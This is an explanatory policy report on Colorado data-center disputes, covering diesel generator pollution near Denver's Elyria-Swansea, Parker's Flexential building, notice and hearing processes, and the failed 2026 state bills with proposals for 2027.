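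The neighborhood was heavily polluted long before CoreSite arrived. It has two major highways, an oil refinery nearby and soil contaminated by past metal smelting. CoreSite's filing with the state ranks the neighborhood's exposure to toxic air pollutants above that of 93% of Colorado's census tracts, and its particulate pollution at the top, Capital & Main reported. A state-funded study found significantly more asthma hospitalizations there than in Denver as a whole, and concluded that air pollution probably contributes to the area's higher rates of childhood asthma.

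The state's extra protections for areas like this made little difference here. The permit lists the neighborhood as a "Cumulatively Impacted Community," where polluters must use reasonably available controls, but regulators decided that the ordinary federal standards for emergency engines were enough. CoreSite could therefore install Tier 2 engines, although residents had asked for a cleaner design. Tier 4 engines, the cleanest federal class, may emit only about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide as Tier 2 engines.

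CoreSite vice president Erick Bromfield told a Denver council committee that a data center is "not really too different from a big office building, 99% of the time." That is a fair description of the site's exhaust on an ordinary day, but a long outage could expose people with asthma nearby to exhaust from 14 generator engines of 5,040 horsepower each. Moving the generators or buying cleaner ones would reduce that risk far more than further limits on testing would.

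Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, says some data centers have asked to run their generators when the grid is short of power. Large customers that accept the interruptions Xcel proposes might run diesel generators during them, often on hot days when ozone is already high. DE3's permit prevents this unless CoreSite gets a new permit and installs engines that meet Tier 4 standards.

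QTS has applied to add 98 diesel generators to the 40 it already runs in Aurora, and the state will take public comments for 30 days before deciding, according to BTW Media. The total of 138 would be nearly ten times the number at DE3.

### Heat, health and property values

McDonnell also warned the commissioners about heat, worse health and lower property values. Of these, the evidence is strongest for health effects. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies diesel exhaust as carcinogenic to humans, and few scientists doubt that it aggravates asthma. But the harm depends on how much exhaust people breathe, and a few hours of generator testing a year is a much smaller exposure than living beside a highway. Parker residents would have less reason to worry than the patients at the Elyria-Swansea clinic, unless Flexential's generators run far more often than CoreSite's.

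Ren and his colleagues estimated that air pollution linked to data centers could cause as many as 1,300 premature deaths a year nationwide by 2030, CPR News reported. Google, Microsoft and Meta objected that the researchers had overestimated how often generators run and ignored the companies' investments in renewable energy. The national estimate can't be applied to one building in Colorado. Some of the pollution linked to data centers comes from power plants, so it may affect people living near those plants rather than the data center's neighbors, Michael Craig of the University of Michigan told Signal Cleveland.

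At full load, Parker's data center would release about 29 MW of heat from a 17-acre site, or roughly 420 watts per square meter, about twice the average sunlight over a full day and night. That could warm the air near the fence, but wind would disperse the heat quickly, and the effect on a house several hundred feet away is much harder to predict. A Federation of American Scientists memo describes data centers as "permanent heat islands" but includes no temperature measurements.

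McDonnell's prediction about property values is also unproven. KOAA's report includes no sales data to support it, and Flexential's building has not opened yet. Constant noise could plausibly deter people from buying the nearest homes. A fair test would compare how sale prices change after the opening for those homes and for similar homes farther away.

### What data centers would have to measure

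The Federation of American Scientists argues that Colorado needs independent measurements before it can settle such disputes. Its memo proposes that data centers using 10 MW or more report their electricity use, on-site power generation, water use and water discharge to the state health department every month. Operators could face fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and those who repeatedly failed to report could lose the chance to connect future projects to the grid. Nebraska's legislature unanimously passed similar reporting requirements in April.

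The state would also monitor air quality and temperature at the fence of sites that have a capacity of at least 10 MW and are within three miles of homes, schools or farms. It would publish the readings almost immediately. A separate two-year study would measure low-frequency noise and interview residents affected by it. Data center companies would pay for the work through fees.

Monthly water reports would be cheap and would quickly show whether Faunce's figure of 600,000 gallons was right. But the proposal could exclude the buildings in dispute. Flexential plans to open with 9 MW and CoreSite expects DE3 to use about half its 18 MW, so either might average less than 10 MW and not have to report. The proposal would also let the state combine figures by county to protect trade secrets, which could hide Parker's water use in a total for Douglas County.

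In Elyria-Swansea, a single air monitor could not easily separate CoreSite's exhaust from that of the highways and the refinery. Generator records would help. CoreSite's permit already requires an hour meter on every engine and monthly records of fuel and emissions, which the state can inspect on request. Colorado could start by publishing those records, without waiting for new monitors or a new law.

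Residents have also proposed a Good Neighbor Agreement directly to CoreSite. Under the proposal, which 215 people living near DE3 signed, the company would disclose its energy and water needs, measure its pollution and pay for an independent health study. CoreSite entered city-sponsored mediation and said in June that it was still working toward an agreement.

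## Who should decide: public hearings, local control and state law

DE3's neighbors are bargaining directly with CoreSite partly because Denver never held a public hearing on the building. Parker held hearings on Flexential's data center, but many people who now oppose it say they didn't know about them.

### How Parker approved Flexential's building

The project had been on Parker's public development map since 2021. Nobody opposed it at the town planning commission's hearing in January 2024, and the town council rezoned the land in February. Many neighbors learned of the data center only in 2026, the year PCL finished the structure.

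The town says it gave proper notice. Its process is hard to fault on paper, since the council made the final decision and the project had been on the map for more than two years before the hearing. Parker's council is elected and its planning commission is appointed, according to the Town of Parker's *Administration and Procedures*. Voters could therefore hold elected officials responsible for the rezoning, which Denver's voters could not do for CoreSite's building.

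Residents say the notice did not reach them. *Stop the construction of a data center in our neighborhood*, a 336-signature petition to the council, says the project went ahead "without a transparent consultation process." It asks for a delay until after an impact assessment and a community vote. A second petition, *Stop the Flexential data center in Parker, Colorado*, says the site is less than half a mile from homes, preschools and parks.

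Both sides can be right. Notice of a rezoning usually means a newspaper announcement, a sign on the property and letters to the nearest owners. Someone half a mile away would probably not get a letter, and someone who moved to Parker in 2025 could not have received one. But poor notice may not fully explain the empty hearing. Data centers were much less controversial in January 2024, and some of today's opponents might have read about this one then without being concerned.

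The two-year gap matters because the deadlines for legally challenging a rezoning are short. Colorado voters can force a referendum, but they generally have to file a petition within 30 days, and opponents who want to sue usually have 28 days. Both deadlines passed in the spring of 2024, about two years before the petition for a vote. By then, Flexential had an approved plan and a building under construction, and Parker could hardly have stopped the project without paying compensation.

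The town might have solved this problem at little cost by mailing letters to every address within half a mile while residents could still act. Another hearing would not have solved it.

### Projects that need no hearing

CoreSite's neighbors did not get a council vote on the data center because Denver had already zoned the land for industry, according to KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist-backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026). Planners call such a project a use by right, meaning staff must approve it if it meets the written standards.

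Uses by right make sense because a company that buys an industrial lot knows what it can build there, and a council can't reject a project just because it is unpopular. But the system relies on elected officials having considered the use when they wrote the code. Denver's code had no category for data centers, so no elected body had decided that they belonged a block from a health clinic and senior housing.

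Douglas County residents got to speak about the Flexential rebate because Van Winkle moved it off the consent agenda, KOAA reported. By then, the tax was the only matter left to decide.

### The two state bills of 2026

State Representatives Alex Valdez and Kyle Brown both sponsored a 2025 bill to offer incentives for data centers, but it died that May, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-280* (2025). In 2026 the two Democrats sponsored rival bills.

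Valdez's House Bill 26-1030 would have exempted qualifying data centers from state sales and use tax for at least 20 years. The state's rate is 2.9%, so a company buying $500 million of equipment would have saved about $14.5 million. In its nonpartisan analysis, *HB 26-1030* (2026), Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated that the exemption would cost the state $59.1 million in the 2028–29 budget year and more after that, assuming that 15 data centers qualified by 2029.

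Senate Bill 26-102, from Brown and Senator Cathy Kipp, would have regulated large data centers instead. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-102* (2026) describes the version Kipp introduced, before she added a limited tax break.

| | House Bill 26-1030 | Senate Bill 26-102, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Valdez, Monica Duran, Kyle Mullica | Kipp, Brown |
| Data centers covered | Those that apply and invest at least $250 million in five years | New ones above 30 MW, or groups of new ones above 60 MW together, and expansions of the same size |
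| Tax break | Full exemption from state sales and use tax for 20 years, with possible extensions | None |
| Renewable power | Targets for some utility plans; all renewable in plans filed from 2040 | Enough to match all electricity use from 2031 |
| Other customers' bills | Utility must find no "unreasonable cost impacts" | Data center pays the full cost of its supply, under a contract of at least 15 years |
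| Jobs | Average pay of at least 110% of the county average; no minimum number | Prevailing wages and apprenticeships |
| Local land-use powers | Unchanged | Unchanged, except that large data centers could not be a use by right |

Senate Bill 102 would have required data centers to match their power use with renewable power over a year, and to match some of it hour by hour. Under annual matching, a data center can buy extra solar power in June to make up for gas power it used on January nights. Hourly matching is much harder because the renewable power has to be available when the servers are running. The Public Utilities Commission would have decided by June 2030 how much hourly matching was feasible.

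The bill's ban on uses by right would have mattered most in places like Weld County, where, as Yellow Scene reported, staff can approve a data center's site plan in some industrial zones. It could also have required the roughly 50 MW Project Taurus in Colorado Springs to get more than a planning department's approval.

The bill would have required developers in neighborhoods that the state considers disproportionately impacted to sign a binding agreement on community benefits and to hold public hearings or comment periods before applying for a permit. Elyria-Swansea would almost certainly have qualified, but DE3 uses only 18 MW, below the bill's 60 MW threshold, and already had its permits. CoreSite's full campus, at 65 to 75 MW, would have crossed the threshold if the state counted the buildings together. The bill would also have required any diesel generators at covered data centers to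 meet the Tier 4 standard, which DE3's engines do not meet.

Parker would have gained nothing from the bill. Flexential's building falls just short of 30 MW, and the town had held its hearings anyway.

### Why both bills failed

Valdez chaired the House Energy and Environment Committee but couldn't find enough votes there for his own bill. He rescheduled its hearing three times, and Duran, the House majority leader, withdrew as a sponsor in April, according to The Colorado Sun. A 58-page amendment with stronger environmental rules did not win over the bill's opponents, as TSS Colorado's *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards* (2026) reported. On 7 May Valdez asked the committee to postpone the bill indefinitely, which is how Colorado legislators usually kill a bill. The committee agreed 11–2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for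 HB26-1030* (2026).

The main objection was the cost. In a statement published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, Kathy White of the Colorado Fiscal Institute said the state couldn't afford the tax break while it faced a budget shortfall of nearly $1 billion. The bill would also have reduced tax credits for low-income families, because the size of those credits depends on how much revenue the state collects. Legislative Council Staff estimated that reduction at about $106 million in 2027–28, more than three times the cost of the exemption that year.

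By April this second problem had mostly disappeared. New forecasts showed that the state would probably collect too little to pay the credits for the next two years, with or without the bill, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The exemption would then simply have been a loss to the state budget.

Other states' experience also hurt the bill. Westword's *Both Colorado Data Center Bills Rejected in Final Days* (2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 28 of the 38 states with sales tax incentives for data centers considered rolling them back in 2026. Valdez blamed environmental groups, saying nothing would satisfy them, and predicted that Wyoming would get the economic benefits.

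Kipp then tried to combine the two approaches. Over the weekend she rewrote Senate Bill 102 to offer two 15-year tax exemptions a year, for which companies would compete on clean energy, water use and job quality. Companies could have won exemptions from 2029 through 2034, so at most 12 data centers would have received one. According to *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?* (Best, 2026), she sent out the new version at about 10 p.m. on Sunday. The hearing was on Monday afternoon, and the session was due to end on Wednesday.

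Kipp arrived at the Capitol on Monday believing she had the votes, but found the electricians' and pipefitters' unions lobbying against the bill because they wanted larger incentives. The committee postponed it 9–0 at her request (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary for SB26-102*, 2026). Mullica, a sponsor of the rival bill, was one of the nine who voted to postpone.

Senator Byron Pelton, a Republican and former Logan County commissioner, said he was puzzled that the unions wanted incentives for data centers after opposing artificial intelligence. These two unions have a reason to want the incentives, because their members help build data centers.

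Industry representatives also opposed the bill, saying it was too restrictive for buildings that need uninterrupted power, according to The Denver Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers kill both major data center bills* (2026). Utilities did not support it either. Someone in the utility sector told Best that several provisions were a problem, including the hourly balancing of clean energy, which Best calls physically impossible. That criticism is fair for a strict 100% rule but not for the bill as introduced, which let the commission set a lower percentage.

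Colorado Counties Inc., which represents county governments, opposed the bill. One of Best's sources said local governments thought it intruded on their authority to decide where data centers go. Pelton said commissioners had been texting him all morning that the bill was "still not there yet."

Kipp told Best that one more week would have been enough. That seems optimistic, given how many groups still objected, but the late rewrite clearly lost her votes. Several senators told her they would not rewrite such an important bill with three days left.

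Senator Lisa Cutter, who chaired the committee, lamented that Colorado now had neither incentives nor guardrails. That was true only of state law. Douglas County approved its own incentive three months later, and Weld County had adopted its own rules in April.

### The proposals for 2027

The next session opens on 11 January. Lawmakers expect to consider everything from a moratorium to tax incentives (Slevin, 2026, *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*).

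Representative Junie Joseph, a Boulder Democrat, is drafting a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. It would last until the state has comprehensive rules to protect communities, water and affordable energy, according to Focal News. New York is the only state with a similar pause. In July, it stopped construction of large data centers for up to a year, according to the Associated Press article *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

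Joseph's proposal appears to have no fixed end date, so the largest developers would need lawmakers to pass rules before they could build. In 2026, by contrast, the industry could oppose Senate Bill 102 and keep building if it failed. But people who want a permanent ban would have a reason to block the rules, and the legislature has not managed to pass any so far.

The moratorium would leave most of Colorado's current disputes to local governments. Joseph is concerned with facilities that can require hundreds of megawatts. Flexential's building, CoreSite's campus and Project Taurus don't fit that description, but the nearly 2-gigawatt project that officials discussed in Logan County would.

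*CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026), from the environmental group Colorado Coalition for Livable Climate, calls for a statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers and asks every local government to adopt its own pause or ban in the meantime. The coalition also opposes state and local tax incentives for these data centers under current conditions.

Kipp and Brown plan to bring back their bill, starting from the failed compromise, but have not said what they will change. In May Kipp told the committee that the new version would include incentives. By November she expected little support for tax breaks, because data centers had become even less popular. She still expects someone to introduce a competing incentive bill, though Valdez is term-limited and will not be there to sponsor it.

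Governor-elect Phil Weiser, a Democrat, wants a data center law to be among the first bills he signs. "The public is demanding it," he said after the election. He wants protections against higher electric bills but also sees data centers as a source of jobs in Pueblo and northwestern Colorado, where coal-fired power plants are due to close. His spokesperson, Lawrence Pacheco, said Weiser is open to tax incentives in such places but does not want to force data centers on towns that don't want them.

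Weiser's offer to the industry is narrower than that of the outgoing governor, Jared Polis, who supported a permanent sales and use tax exemption for data centers. It may also be hard to carry out. Rio Blanco County, in the northwest, is part of the region Weiser hopes to help, but it adopted a moratorium in July. Developers may not want to build in the region either, since nearly all of the state's data centers are on the Front Range.

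Weiser is right that the public wants some kind of regulation, but the polling gives little indication of which kind. In April, the environmental group Conservation Colorado found that 91% of 800 likely voters wanted "common-sense rules" to protect people and natural resources from "unrestricted data center growth," wording that few people would oppose. Best found the results confusing because they also gave a "net" figure of 82%, which is the 91% who agreed minus the 9% who disagreed. Net support was 94% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans, so a loosely worded promise of regulation is popular in both parties.

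### A state minimum or local control

Brown says the local moratoria show the need for "some kind of floor from the state," Westword reported. A floor is a minimum standard that local governments can exceed but not weaken. The argument for a floor is that a data center affects people well outside the city or county that approves it, and that a developer can avoid strict rules by moving a short distance. Boulder County, for example, allows only 50 kilowatts, while neighboring Weld County has approved a data center whose first phase alone is to use 27,500 kilowatts.

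Local rules are weakest on electricity because most cities and counties have no control over electric rates. State rules also have gaps. The large-load tariff would not cover cooperatives such as CORE, and the emissions targets do not cover off-grid power plants. These gaps are the best reason for a statewide law because only the state can close them.

The state could also save local governments from duplicating each other's work. Senate Bill 102 would have required it to publish model zoning codes for large data centers by 30 June 2027, at an estimated cost of $400,000 for consultants. Denver is spending the same amount on its own rules. Phillips County, with about 4,500 residents, could not easily afford a comparable study, but it could adapt a model code.

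The Colorado Municipal League argues for local control. "Land use and zoning decisions are best made locally," its executive director, Kevin Bommer, said in a statement to The Center Square, quoted in *Denver plans to block development of new data centers*. He said these decisions depend on close engagement with residents and businesses. Counties also want different things. Logan County might welcome a $15 billion project on its farmland that Boulder County would reject, and a single state rule on location would probably suit neither.

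Bommer added that in home-rule cities, zoning is a matter of "local and municipal concern." In Colorado, a home-rule city's ordinance can override a conflicting state law on a purely local matter, but state law wins if the courts decide that the state also has a significant interest. A court could therefore let a city decide where a data center goes, since its distance from homes looks like a local matter, but uphold state rules on power, since its effect on the grid seems to reach beyond the city.

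The two sides are closer than the fight over Senate Bill 102 suggests. As introduced, the bill let local governments ban or allow data centers, provided that large ones were not a use by right. Bev Stables, a lobbyist for the league, said in November that lawmakers could direct state officials to give local governments a framework for regulating data centers. Model codes would provide that framework without forcing any town to adopt it.

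The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the state should require. A mandatory hearing for large projects is easy to defend, because local officials would still decide. It would cause developers some delay and uncertainty, but far less than a moratorium does. Given Parker's experience, the state should also set a minimum distance for mailed notices, because otherwise few neighbors could know about the hearings.

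Fort Collins lost its oil and gas moratorium because it conflicted with state law. If lawmakers pass a data center bill in 2027 that doesn't clearly preserve local powers, a developer could challenge Lochbuie's five-year pause or Boulder County's 50-kilowatt limit on the same grounds.
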